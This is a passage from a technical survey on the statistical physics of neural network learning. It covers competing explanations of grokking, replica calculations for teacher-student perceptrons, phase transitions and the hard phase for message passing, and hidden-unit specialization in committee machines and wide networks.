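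Lakkapragada calls this consistent with the hypothesis, but the formula with a positive $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$ predicts a rising line. The experiment also didn't measure the height of the barrier, which is part of Arrhenius's law. The analysis omits the 332 runs that had not grokked, some of which may have had the longest delays. A second test, on 60 small networks of the polygon type, gave a slope of the opposite sign. That sign changed with the method for detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada judges the test inconclusive.

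### Barrier, glass or drift

*Noise-driven escape from metastable phases explains grokking in deep neural networks* attributes the delay before a network generalizes to a barrier between states. In deep linear networks, changing the strength of weight decay produces first-order transitions, and a network can stay in its old state until noise moves it over the barrier into a better one.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare memorization to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, and generalization to the glass's slow relaxation. They measured entropy and found no barrier between the two states, which they count as evidence against grokking being a first-order phase transition. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) objects that such measurements don't describe the training dynamics, and that the glass account simply attributes the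 delay in generalization to weak gradients.

Grokking may not need noise. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir prove that under noise-free gradient descent in continuous time, with a small weight decay $\gamma$, the weights first settle where the gradient of the loss is near zero and then, after a time of order $1/\gamma$, drift towards a smaller norm. For example, with two weights $a$ and $b$ and the loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$, training quickly brings $ab$ close to 1. The difference $a^2-b^2$ then decays as $e^{-2\gamma t}$, so at $\gamma = 0.001$ it takes about 350 units of time to halve.

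Experiments could distinguish a delay caused by a barrier from one caused by drift. Noise-driven escape over a barrier happens at a random moment, so the delay should vary widely between runs and shrink sharply as noise increases. Drift should take a similar time in runs with similar starting points, and about twice as long if weight decay is halved.

### A learning coefficient for unfinished training

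Ohzeki proposes a version of the theory that doesn't assume equilibrium. If we repeat a noisy training procedure many times for a fixed number of steps, the final weights have some density $q_R$. The label $R$ stands for the algorithm, its temperature schedule and the number of steps. Ohzeki writes

$$q_R(w) \propto \varphi_R(w)\,e^{-nL_R(w)},$$

where $\varphi_R$ is a smooth factor and $L_R$ is an effective loss. If $L_R$ is analytic, Watanabe's argument applies to it and gives a finite-time free energy of about $nL_{R,\min} + \lambda_R\log n$, along with a matching version of WBIC. The aim is to compare what different pairs of model and algorithm achieve with the same computing budget. The coefficient $\lambda_R$ can rise or fall during training, and it approaches $\lambda$ if the algorithm eventually equilibrates. Ohzeki presents the formula for $q_R$ as a modelling step rather than a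 theorem about all learning dynamics, and reports no experiments.

A single flat direction shows how much $\lambda_R$ depends on the procedure. Suppose Langevin dynamics at $\beta = 1$ starts from $w = 0$ and runs for a time $t$, defined as the learning rate times the number of steps. The final weight then has variance $2t/n$, so $L_R = w^2/(4t)$. This is quadratic, so $\lambda_R$ is $1/2$ at every finite $t$, although the true $\lambda$ of a flat direction is zero. If the starting points instead cover a fixed range, the final weights don't concentrate as $n$ grows, so $\lambda_R$ is zero at every finite $t$.

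Ohzeki suggests estimating $\lambda_R$ with the usual local estimator around the final weights. But that estimator measures the shape of $L_n$, not $L_R$, and would return zero in both cases.

### Opposing staircases

Levine asks for a proof in a case where the training path and the loss are explicit. A deep linear network multiplies several weight matrices to fit a target matrix. If training starts from small, suitably aligned weights, the network learns the target's singular values one at a time, largest first. With two matrices, the learned part $a$ of a singular value $s$ follows $\tau\dot a = 2a(s-a)$, where $\tau$ sets the time scale. The loss falls in steps, with each plateau near a saddle where the network has learned only the $k$ largest singular values.

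The open problem "Opposing staircases" is whether a measure of complexity rises as the loss falls. The first difficulty is defining this measure at a saddle, because $\lambda$ describes how the volume of good parameters shrinks around a minimum, and a saddle has lower losses nearby. Levine suggests one candidate, the exponent with which the volume of parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below, shrinks as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

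A small case suggests that this candidate won't work. For the loss $\frac12(s-ab)^2$, the saddle is at $a = b = 0$, where the loss changes by about $-s\,ab$. The region $|ab| < \varepsilon/s$ has exponent 1. At the minimum, where $ab = s$, the exponent is $1/2$, so the candidate decreases when it should increase. In larger networks with two weight matrices, it equals 1 at every saddle because the loss there curves upward in some directions and downward in others, so it cannot increase from one saddle to the next.

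With a suitable measure, a proof would show that even noise-free training can visit solutions in order of increasing Bayesian complexity. A refutation would mean that the rise in $\lambda$ seen in the polygon experiments is not a general rule. Neither result would cover nonlinear networks or batch noise.

### The sceptic's case and the reply

A sceptic can accept every theorem about posteriors and still doubt that posteriors describe training. SGD's noise acts in a small share of directions, the polygon training runs did not show the posterior's main transition, and weight decay can produce grokking without noise. The equilibrium formulas also have no variable for training time. Researchers have counted both a rising $\lambda$ in the polygon experiments and a falling $\lambda$ in grokking as support for the Bayesian picture.

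*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows how to tune SGD with a constant learning rate so that its stationary distribution is as close as possible to the posterior in KL divergence, but the match can still be poor. Suppose a correctly specified regular model has curvatures 1 and 100 in two directions, so that the posterior variances are $1/n$ and $0.01/n$. If the gradient noise is proportional to curvature, SGD gives both directions the same variance, and the best choice is about $0.02/n$. This is 50 times too small in the first direction and twice too large in the second.

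A better reply doesn't require SGD to sample from the posterior. In the polygon network, the training plateaus and the posterior's phases are the same critical points because both depend on the same loss function. On this view, free energy indicates which solution is more stable, while timing depends on barriers, noise and weight decay. Similarly, physicists can use equilibrium theory to calculate that a crystal is more stable than a glass without predicting when the glass will crystallize. One can test the claim about stability by starting a Langevin run from each of two trained solutions at the same temperature. If both runs settle into the same mixture of solutions, that mixture shows which one has the higher posterior probability. If each stays near its starting point, a barrier still separates them, and one has to calculate the two free energies separately to compare them.

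## The replica method and the perceptron

In a fixed model, the transition from one solution to another never becomes fully sharp, however much data arrive. Physicists obtain sharp transitions by letting the number of weights $d$ grow with the number of examples $n$, at a fixed ratio $\alpha = n/d$. Their standard example is the perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights. Watanabe doubts that such a limit exists for many layered networks, but accepts it for models built on a single inner product of weights and inputs, such as the perceptron.

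### From magnets to learning

In 1982 John Hopfield pointed out that simple neural networks resemble disordered magnets, and physicists began to study how such networks store memories. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, credits Elizabeth Gardner with leading this work toward a theory of learning. In 1988 Gardner held the data fixed, let the weights vary, and asked what share of all possible weights reproduces the data.

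Gardner's labels were random, so there was no rule to learn. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) applied the same methods to labels generated by a reference perceptron. In 1990 Levin, Tishby and Solla derived a Gibbs distribution over layered networks by requiring that minimizing the total error be equivalent to maximum likelihood. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) set out the replica calculation alongside two simpler approximations.

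### A student and a teacher

A perceptron with weights $w$ gives an input $x$ the label 1 if $w\cdot x$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise. Suppose a "teacher" perceptron with unknown weights $w^*$ labels $n$ random inputs, each made of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. A "student" perceptron has to reproduce these labels. In the continuous version, $w$ can be any vector of length $\sqrt d$. In the binary version, every weight is 1 or $-1$.

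The order parameter is the overlap $R = w\cdot w^*/d$, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. Student and teacher disagree on inputs that lie between the planes $w\cdot x = 0$ and $w^*\cdot x = 0$, so the student's error on fresh inputs is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos R.$$

An overlap of 0 means guessing at random, and an overlap of 0.9 means an error of 14%.

The likelihood of a student is 1 if it reproduces every label and 0 otherwise. Its energy is therefore either zero or infinite, and changing $\beta$ has no effect. The posterior is spread evenly over the students that fit, and $Z$ is the share of the prior that they occupy. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, call this share the Gardner volume and point out that it equals the marginal likelihood. In the binary version, $2^dZ$ is the number of students that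 fit.

As before, the training set is quenched disorder, so we average $\log Z$. Averaging $Z$ instead can give a badly wrong result in a large perceptron. Suppose $\log Z$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, both proportional to $d$. A typical data set then has a volume near $e^{\mu}$, but the average volume is $e^{\mu+s^2/2}$, which is exponentially larger.

### The calculation with copies

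The replica method starts from an identity. When $r$ is small, $Z^r = e^{r\log Z}$ is close to $1 + r\log Z$, and therefore

$$\langle\log Z\rangle = \lim_{r\to0}\frac{\langle Z^r\rangle - 1}{r},$$

where the angle brackets average over data sets. In the Gaussian example, $\langle Z^r\rangle = e^{r\mu + r^2s^2/2}$, and the limit correctly gives $\mu$.

For a whole number $r$, we can read $Z^r$ as the probability that $r$ students, drawn independently from the prior, all fit the same data. These students are the replicas. The examples are independent, so for a given set of students, averaging over the data gives the $n$th power of the probability that they all agree with the teacher on one random input.

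On a single input, the quantities $w^*\cdot x/\sqrt d$ and $w_a\cdot x/\sqrt d$ for the $r$ students are jointly Gaussian. Their covariances are the overlaps $q_{ab} = w_a\cdot w_b/d$ between students and $R_a = w_a\cdot w^*/d$ with the teacher. The probability of agreement, $P_r$, therefore depends on the weights only through these overlaps. Let $e^{d\,s_r}$ be the prior probability that the students have a given set of overlaps. Then for large $d$,

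$$\langle Z^r\rangle \approx \max_{q,R}\,\exp\Big(d\,\big[s_r(q,R) + \alpha\log P_r(q,R)\big]\Big).$$

A single set of overlaps dominates because the exponent is proportional to $d$. The calculation therefore replaces an average over $rd$ weights with a search over $r(r+1)/2$ overlaps.

To let $r$ go to zero, we need a formula in which $r$ appears as an ordinary number rather than as the size of a matrix. Since the replicas are interchangeable, the natural guess is that all the $q_{ab}$ equal a single value $q$ and all the $R_a$ equal a single value $R$. This assumption is called replica symmetry.

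Here $q$ and $R$ are also equal. If the teacher is drawn from the prior, then given the data it is another draw from the posterior, so a student overlaps with the teacher as much, on average, as with another student. Physicists call this the Nishimori condition, and it requires the student's prior and likelihood to match the teacher's.

For binary weights, Lucibello and Malatesta end up with two equations:

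$$R = \int Dz\,\tanh\!\big(\sqrt{\hat R}\,z + \hat R\big), \qquad \hat R = \frac{\alpha}{\pi\sqrt{1-R^2}}\int \frac{Dz}{Q\big(\sqrt{R/(1+R)}\;z\big)}.$$

Here $Dz$ denotes averaging over a standard Gaussian variable $z$, and $Q(x)$ is the probability that such a variable exceeds $x$. $\hat R$ is the signal-to-noise ratio in a problem where one observes each of the teacher's weights once, with added Gaussian noise. The first equation gives the overlap that one could reach from such observations. The second gives the signal strength that the examples supply when the overlap is $R$. At one example per weight, both equations hold at $R = 0.56$, which gives an error of 31%.

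The derivation has two gaps. It extends a formula for whole numbers to values of $r$ near zero, but the formula's values at whole numbers do not determine the extension. For example, $\sin(\pi r)$ is zero at every whole number, but adding it to $\langle Z^r\rangle$ would change the limit by $\pi$. The derivation also sends $d$ to infinity before $r$ goes to zero, whereas the identity requires the opposite order.

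### Typical and average numbers of students

The annealed approximation avoids both gaps by averaging $Z$ itself, which amounts to setting $r = 1$. For binary weights it gives

$$\frac1d\log\langle 2^dZ\rangle \approx \max_R\left[S(R) + \alpha\log\left(1 - \frac{\arccos R}{\pi}\right)\right],$$

where $S(R)$ is the logarithm, per weight, of the number of students with overlap $R$. In the coin example the annealed penalty was exactly zero, because the true coin could produce any sequence of tosses. This teacher never produces a wrong label, so every example rules out some students and reduces the average volume.

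Solving both sets of equations numerically gives the following values. The error columns refer to a student drawn at random from those that fit.

| Examples per weight, $\alpha$ | Log of typical number of students, per weight | Log of average number, per weight | Error, replica method | Error, annealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 41% | 41% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 31% | 33% |
| 1.245 | 0 | 0.065 | 26%, then 0 | 29% |
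| 1.448 | 0 (teacher only) | 0 | 0 | 25%, then 0 |

The approximation is good when data are scarce and misleading near the transition. With 1,000 weights and 1,300 examples, the average number of wrong students that fit the data is about $10^{20}$, but for a typical data set there are none. Wrong students fit only rare data sets, but when one fits, a vast number of similar students usually fit too, which raises the average. In *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Lyuu and Rivin proved for inputs made of $\pm1$ values that the average number grows exponentially with $d$ up to $\alpha = 1.44797$ and vanishes above it.

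The annealed approximation can also be exact. Biehl considers a Gibbs posterior whose loss is the number of wrong labels, and lets $\beta$ go to zero while $a = \alpha\beta$ stays fixed. Each example then has so little influence that a student's training error matches its error on fresh inputs. For binary weights, this simpler problem has the same kind of jump, at $a \approx 1.69$.

### Gradual learning with continuous weights

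With continuous weights, the error falls smoothly as $\alpha$ grows. The prior volume of students with overlap $R$ is proportional to $(1-R^2)^{d/2}$, which for a small error $\varepsilon$ scales as $\varepsilon^d$. A student with error $\varepsilon$ fits all $n$ examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, or about $e^{-\alpha d\varepsilon}$. The annealed calculation therefore maximizes $\log\varepsilon - \alpha\varepsilon$, which gives $\varepsilon = 1/\alpha$.

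The replica method gives the same power of $\alpha$ with a smaller constant. For large $\alpha$, a student drawn from the posterior has an error of about $0.625/\alpha$. The best possible predictor, which takes a vote over the whole posterior, has an error of about $0.442/\alpha$. At 100 examples per weight, the errors are about 0.6% and 0.4%.

The ratio of the two constants, $\sqrt2$, follows from the overlaps. In a large perceptron, the vote gives the same labels as a perceptron whose weights are the posterior mean. Because two draws have overlap $q = R$, the posterior mean has length $\sqrt{Rd}$, and the cosine of its angle with the teacher is $R/\sqrt R = \sqrt R$. When $R = 1-\delta$ with $\delta$ small, the angle to the teacher is about $\sqrt{2\delta}$ for a single draw and about $\sqrt\delta$ for the mean. *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm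 for Learning* (1991) finds that the ratio also approaches $\sqrt2$ when some of the labels are wrong.

### Why binary weights produce a jump

Binary students can't approach the teacher gradually, because even the closest ones make too many mistakes to fit the data. If a student differs from the teacher in a small share $p$ of its weights, then $R = 1-2p$ and the error is about $\frac2\pi\sqrt p$. The logarithm of the number of such students is roughly $d\,p\log(1/p)$, while the logarithm of the probability that a given one fits the data is about $-\frac2\pi\alpha d\sqrt p$. For small $p$, $\sqrt p$ is much larger than $p\log(1/p)$, so none of these students fits the data.

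With 1,000 weights, for example, 1,000 students differ from the teacher in a single weight. Each has an error of 2% and a chance of about $3\times10^{-12}$ of fitting 1,300 examples.

The wrong students that fit are therefore all far from the teacher. Their number falls as examples accumulate, until at $\alpha = 1.245$ it is no longer exponentially large in $d$ and their entropy per weight reaches zero. They still have an error of 26% at that point. Beyond it only the teacher remains, so the error drops to zero. With continuous weights there is always some volume closer to the teacher, so the posterior can keep shrinking without a jump.

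This is a first-order transition, with $\alpha$ as the control parameter. The derivative of $\log Z$ per weight with respect to $\alpha$ is the average log probability that the posterior gives to the next label. It jumps from $-0.39$ to zero, because after the transition every label is predictable.

Györgyi found the transition in 1990, building on work by Gardner and Derrida. Papers differ slightly on its location. Lucibello and Malatesta give 1.245, and solving their equations numerically confirms this. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) gives 1.249.

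### The metastable range

The equations still have a solution with a low overlap when $\alpha$ is between 1.245 and about 1.492. The logarithm of the number of students is negative there, so this solution no longer describes students that fit all the data. A training procedure that tolerates some errors can still get stuck among poor students that fit most of the data. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) describes this as a metastable spin-glass state that coexists with perfect generalization. Biehl notes that simulations of training show hysteresis, meaning the outcome depends on whether $\alpha$ is rising or falling.

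The upper end of the range also limits generalized approximate message passing, the best-understood algorithm for this problem. The algorithm keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for every weight and updates them repeatedly from the data. Barbier and colleagues use the fact that, in a large perceptron, its progress follows the two equations for $R$ and $\hat R$, solved alternately from zero overlap. The algorithm therefore stops at the low-overlap solution while that solution exists. It finds the teacher only above $\alpha \approx 1.493$, although the data already determine the teacher above 1.245.

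Barbier and colleagues call the interval between these two values the hard phase. They knew of no efficient algorithm that does better there and were inclined to think none exists. Metastable states may persist further, up to at least 1.628 according to an earlier replica study. That study focused on algorithms that sample from the posterior, which could get trapped where message passing does not.

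### Random labels and broken symmetry

Replica symmetry can fail when there is no teacher. Gardner's original problem asks how many labels a perceptron can fit when the labels are coin flips. For binary weights, the replica-symmetric formula predicts that the students that fit all the labels become more alike as $\alpha$ grows, until they coincide at $\alpha = 4/\pi \approx 1.27$. This cannot be the capacity, because $d$ binary weights hold only $d$ bits, too few to store $1.27\,d$ random labels.

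Krauth and Mézard found the correct answer in 1989. The formula's entropy reaches zero at $\alpha \approx 0.833$, where the students still differ in about 22% of their weights. Above that ratio, the formula gives less than one student, so it no longer applies. Lucibello and Malatesta report that mathematicians proved this value in 2024.

Giorgio Parisi's replica symmetry breaking addresses such failures by dropping the assumption of a single overlap. In the simplest picture, as Wang describes it, the distribution splits into separate clusters, and two draws from the same cluster have a larger overlap than two draws from different clusters. With random labels there is also no teacher to act as an extra draw from the posterior, so the Nishimori condition cannot be used.

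### Rigorous bounds for finite classes

Mathematicians first confirmed the jump without replicas. In *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991), Baum and Lyuu proved that $2.0821\,d$ random examples are enough to rule out every binary student except the teacher, with probability approaching 1 as $d$ grows. Lyuu and Rivin lowered this to $1.448\,d$ by calculating the average number of remaining students.

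In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues turned the same idea into a general theory for finite sets of rules. They avoided replicas because nobody had justified the exchange of limits. They started from the fact that a rule with error $\varepsilon$ fits all $n$ examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The chance that any bad rule fits them all is at most the sum of these probabilities over the bad rules.

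The textbook bound treats every bad rule as if its error were the smallest one to be excluded. Haussler and colleagues instead group the rules into shells of equal error. If there are at most $e^{d\,s(\varepsilon)}$ rules with error $\varepsilon$, the expected number of survivors in that shell is at most

$$\exp\Big(d\,\big[s(\varepsilon) + \alpha\log(1-\varepsilon)\big]\Big).$$

The first term is an entropy, and $-\alpha\log(1-\varepsilon)$ acts as an energy. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the largest error at which the two are equal. Haussler and colleagues prove that, as $n$ and $d$ grow together, every rule that fits the data perfectly has an error of at most about $\varepsilon^*$, with probability approaching 1. The bound therefore applies to any algorithm that finds such a rule, whether or not it samples from a posterior.

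For the binary perceptron, $\varepsilon^*$ is 50% at one example per weight, falls to 25% at $\alpha = 1.448$, and then drops to zero. The textbook bound has no such drop. With 10,000 weights, it guarantees perfect generalization only after about 1.1 million examples, whereas the shell bound needs about 14,500. The shell bound's threshold of 1.448 is higher than the replica value of 1.245 because the sum ignores the tendency of similar students to survive together. Haussler and colleagues accept the replica value as the true transition for a randomly chosen student, and note that exhaustive computer searches with up to 32 weights are consistent with it.

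They also show that a sharp transition can occur even when $n$ does not grow in proportion to $d$. In one case, each rule requires some subset of $N$ binary variables all to equal 1, and the true rule requires none, so it accepts every input. Each random example eliminates about half of the remaining variables, because a variable that was 0 in an accepted input cannot be a requirement. Perfect generalization begins at about $\log_2 N$ examples, which is 20 for a million variables. If the true rule instead rejects every input, the error falls gradually.

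The method requires knowing how the inputs are distributed. It also doesn't apply directly to continuous weights, because the sum over rules diverges when the set of rules is infinite.

### Proofs of the replica formula

Barbier and colleagues proved the replica-symmetric formula for a broad class of one-layer models. The output can be almost any function of $w^*\cdot x$, with or without noise, and the weights can be binary, continuous or mostly zero. The theorem gives the limit of the free energy per weight, the overlap with the true weights and the lowest possible prediction error. It assumes that the entries of the inputs are independent and that the learner knows the distributions of the weights and the noise.

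Their proof never takes $r$ to zero. It gradually transforms the learning problem into simple problems, each involving one number observed through noise, and tracks how the free energy changes. The proof requires the overlap to settle at a single value, and the Nishimori condition is crucial to showing that it does. The theorem establishes the formula, but Barbier and colleagues located the transitions by evaluating it numerically, without rigorous error bounds. This may explain the disagreement between 1.245 and 1.249.

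Later work supports replica symmetry in a wider range of problems. *Strong replica symmetry in high-dimensional optimal Bayesian inference* (2020) shows that overlaps among any number of posterior draws settle at fixed values in general inference problems where the learner knows the true prior and likelihood. The proof assumes that the free energy varies little between data sets and that the learner receives a small amount of extra information about the true weights.

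The theorem covers many models, so it also shows which features produce a jump. If some of the teacher's weights are zero and the rest are Gaussian, the best possible error falls smoothly with $\alpha$. Message passing achieves this error at every $\alpha$, and ordinary logistic regression comes very close.

A different output rule makes learning much harder. Suppose the weights are binary and the label depends only on whether $|w^*\cdot x|/\sqrt d$ exceeds 0.6745, which splits the inputs into two equal classes. Each label carries at most one bit, so determining $d$ binary weights takes at least $d$ labels. Barbier and colleagues find that $d$ labels are also enough, and that the best possible predictor jumps from random guessing to perfect generalization at $\alpha = 1$.

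Message passing needs $\alpha \approx 1.566$ for the same rule. Reversing the sign of every weight leaves the labels unchanged, so the data fit $w^*$ and $-w^*$ equally well, and an overlap of zero remains a stable solution up to $\alpha \approx 1.36$. Barbier and colleagues also trained a neural network with two hidden layers on this rule, but it learned the rule only approximately, even with considerably more examples than message passing needed.

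## Phase transitions in multilayer networks of growing size

Training a perceptron fits a single weight vector, while training a network with a hidden layer fits several and must also divide the task among them. In large networks this division can begin abruptly, at a critical number of examples.

### Committee machines

In a committee machine, $K$ perceptrons receive the same $d$ inputs, and the machine outputs their majority label. As before, a teacher network with random weights labels $n$ random inputs, and a student with the same architecture learns from these labeled examples. Physicists including Schwarze and Hertz studied this model with the replica method in the early 1990s. In *The committee machine* (2018), Aubin, Maillard and colleagues proved the replica formula for any fixed $K$ under one technical assumption.

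The order parameters are the overlaps between student units and teacher units. Two numbers, $R$ and $S$, are usually enough to describe them. $R$ is the overlap of a student unit with its own counterpart in the teacher, and $S$ is its overlap with each of the other teacher units. With few examples $R = S$, so every student unit resembles all the teacher units equally. Beyond a critical number of examples, each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit and $R$ exceeds $S$, which physicists call specialization.

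With two hidden units and Gaussian weights, specialization begins at $n/d \approx 2.04$, and $R - S$ grows continuously from zero. When the number of hidden units $K$ is large but much smaller than $d$, the transition depends on $n/(Kd)$, the number of examples per weight. A specialized solution first appears at 7.17 examples per weight, but it has the lower free energy only above 7.65. At 7.65 the best possible error drops abruptly from a plateau of 28%, so the transition is first-order. With much more data, the error is about 1.25 divided by the number of examples per weight.

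### Interchangeable units and singular parameters

Swapping two hidden units never changes a network's output. If their weight vectors are equal, $w_1 = w_2$, the swap doesn't change the parameters either. For smooth units with fixed outgoing weights, the Fisher matrix is degenerate when $w_1 = w_2$, because moving $w_1$ by $\delta$ and $w_2$ by $-\delta$ changes the output only at second order.

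If the true function has two identical S-shaped units, the excess loss is quadratic in the sum of the two units' weight errors and quartic in their difference. With $d$ inputs, the learning coefficient is $\lambda = d/2 + d/4 = 3d/4$, whereas a regular model with $2d$ weights would have $\lambda = d$.

In the committee machine the teacher's units differ, so the truth is not at a singularity. When data are scarce, the student's posterior is still centred on the set $w_1 = w_2$, because there are too few examples to distinguish the two units. In the two-unit machine with Gaussian weights, the posterior is a single cloud around that set below the threshold and splits above it into two clouds, one for each way of pairing student units with teacher units. Symmetry breaking and Watanabe's singularities therefore both arise from interchangeable units.

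However, only the centre of the posterior is singular. When the student's prior matches the teacher's, a typical posterior draw has two nearly perpendicular weight vectors, as the teacher does. Below the threshold, the sum of the two vectors is partly consistent across draws, but their difference is not and averages to zero.

### How the activation function changes the transition

Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, compared S-shaped and ReLU units in a soft committee machine, which sums the units' outputs instead of taking a majority. They used a Gibbs posterior with squared error in the limit $\beta \to 0$ with $\alpha = \beta n/(Kd)$ fixed, where the annealed average is exact. The table gives the values of $\alpha$ at which the specialized state becomes dominant.

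| Hidden units | S-shaped | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.7, continuous | 6.1, continuous |
| 5 | 46.6, jump | – |
| 10 | – | 6.2, continuous |
| $K\to\infty$ | 69.1, jump | 6.28, continuous |

The two columns are not on a common scale, since multiplying the activation function by a constant changes the critical $\alpha$. The difference that matters is between a jump and a continuous change, and for large $K$ a short calculation explains it. The formulas of Oostwal and colleagues then reduce to one order parameter, $\Delta = R - S$, and $\beta$ times the free energy, per weight, is

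$$\alpha\,\varepsilon(\Delta) - \tfrac12\log(1-\Delta^2),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error on fresh inputs. The second term is the entropy cost of specializing, which is about $\Delta^2/2$ when $\Delta$ is small.

For ReLU units, a small $\Delta$ lowers the error by about $\Delta^2/4\pi$. In the free energy, this reduction is multiplied by $\alpha$ and opposed by an entropy term of about $\Delta^2/2$, so $\Delta$ starts to grow from zero above $\alpha = 2\pi$. For S-shaped units, the error falls by only about $\Delta^3/24\pi$. However large $\alpha$ is, the entropy term is larger than $\alpha$ times this reduction when $\Delta$ is small enough, so the unspecialized state remains a local minimum and the posterior can specialize only by jumping to a distant state. Comparing the free energies of the two states puts the jump at $\alpha = 69.1$, where $\Delta$ goes from zero to about 0.75.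 The reductions in error differ because a ReLU function has a quadratic component, whereas an S-shaped function is odd, apart from a constant, and has none.

Training can therefore get stuck in the unspecialized state of a large network with S-shaped units. ReLU networks also have a competing state, in which $R$ is smaller than $S$, but it predicts almost equally well. In this state, one student unit points in the opposite direction to its teacher unit, and the other units together supply the missing linear term $z$, since $\max(0,z) = \max(0,-z) + z$.

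Oostwal and colleagues checked these results with Monte Carlo simulations of networks with 50 inputs and four hidden units at $\beta = 1$. The errors followed the predicted pattern for both activations. The researchers biased the start of each run slightly towards one of the competing states, so the simulations confirm that both states persist but don't show how often ordinary training would reach each one.

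Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, extended the ReLU result to lower temperatures with the replica method. For large $K$ they find a continuous transition at

$$\frac{n}{Kd} = \frac{2\pi}{\beta} + \frac{\pi-2}{2}.$$

As the temperature goes to zero, the threshold falls to 0.57 examples per weight. It can be below one because each label is an exact real number, which carries more information than a yes-or-no answer. The result assumes replica symmetry, whose stability was not tested.

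### The gap between the posterior and fast algorithms

For the perceptron with binary weights, there was a range of sample sizes in which the data determined the teacher but approximate message passing could not find it. Aubin and colleagues found the same kind of gap in committee machines, and it widens with the number of hidden units.

Their version of the algorithm estimates the $K$ weights attached to each input jointly. As with the perceptron, it starts from almost no overlap and stops at the first stable solution of the replica equations that it reaches. For two hidden units and 10,000 inputs, the measured errors agreed closely with this prediction.

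| Committee machine | Exact posterior | Message passing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units, Gaussian weights | specializes at $n/d = 2.04$ | specializes at $n/d = 2.04$ |
| 2 units, binary weights | perfect generalization at $n/d = 1.54$ | specializes at 1.58, perfect at 1.99 |
| Many units, Gaussian weights | specializes at $n/(Kd) = 7.65$ | stays unspecialized |

A continuous transition leaves no gap, because the unspecialized solution becomes unstable exactly where the specialized one appears. In the last row, the unspecialized solution stays stable as long as $n$ grows in proportion to $Kd$. Aubin and colleagues conclude that message passing needs a number of examples of order $K^2d$ to reach the optimal error. With 100 hidden units, the posterior specializes at about 765 examples per input dimension, while the algorithm needs some multiple of 10,000.

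Because researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm beats message passing here, Aubin and colleagues take the gap as strong evidence that learning is hard, but nobody has proved it.

### Networks as wide as their inputs

All these calculations assume far fewer hidden units than inputs. If the number of hidden units $k$ is instead proportional to the number of inputs $d$, the network has of order $d^2$ weights and also of order $d^2$ overlaps between student and teacher units, so replacing the weights with overlaps no longer reduces the problem to a few numbers.

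In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2020) solved a deep network of linear units by integrating out the weights one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. Learning is still nonlinear because the weights of different layers multiply one another, but the network can compute only a linear function. Aubin and colleagues show that hidden units with linear activations do not specialize.

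For nonlinear networks, the result depends on the amount of data. According to *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023), kernel methods, which fit a linear combination of fixed features, predict as well as the exact posterior when $n$ is proportional to $d$. Neural networks gain an advantage once $n$ is of order $d^2$, the same order as the number of weights.

In *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024), Maillard and colleagues derived the first closed formula for the best possible error with that much data. Their network has one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. If the outgoing weights are equal, the network's output depends on the weight matrix $W$ only through $W^\top W$. Rotating the hidden units into one another leaves this product unchanged, so with Gaussian weights no amount of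 data can identify individual units, and the network never specializes.

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, treat general activation functions. They write the activation as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which splits the network's function into a linear part, a quadratic part and parts of higher degree. For hidden units with weight vectors $w_i$ and outgoing weights $v_i$, these parts depend on

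$$\sum_i v_i w_i, \qquad \sum_i v_i w_iw_i^\top, \qquad \sum_i v_i\,w_i\otimes w_i\otimes w_i, \quad\dots$$

The linear part is a vector with $d$ entries, the quadratic part is a matrix with $d^2$, and the cubic part is an array with $d^3$. With on the order of $d^2$ examples, the student learns the linear part completely and the quadratic part gradually. It has too few examples to learn the higher parts entry by entry, so they act as noise unless it finds the weight vectors $w_i$ from which all the parts derive.

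This leads to two phases. In the universal phase, the student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher, and the student's error doesn't depend on the shape of the prior on the hidden weights. In the specialization phase, student units align with teacher units and the higher parts become useful. For a ReLU network with half as many hidden units as inputs, equal outgoing weights and label noise of variance 0.1, the switch is predicted at $n/d^2 \approx 5.54$. With 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, this is about 125,000 examples, or 11 per weight.

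This transition is discontinuous, although the one in narrower ReLU networks is continuous. The number of possible rotations among hidden units plausibly explains the difference. A student whose units are a rotated mixture of the teacher's fits the quadratic part as well as one whose units match the teacher's individually. Rotations of $k$ units have about $k^2/2$ free parameters, which is negligible beside $kd$ weights if $k$ is much smaller than $d$, but not if $k$ is proportional to $d$. In a wide network, the rotated students are therefore so numerous that the posterior can learn the quadratic part without specializing. Specializing then improves the fit only to parts of degree three and above, and, as with S-shaped units, this gain is too weak at small overlaps to start a continuous transition.

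### Testing the predictions

In *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), the same group developed a single calculation for both phases and extended it to deeper networks. Its central assumption is that when several networks drawn from the posterior are given the same new input, their outputs are jointly Gaussian. In a ReLU network with 300 inputs, the measured outputs closely matched the predicted Gaussian distributions.

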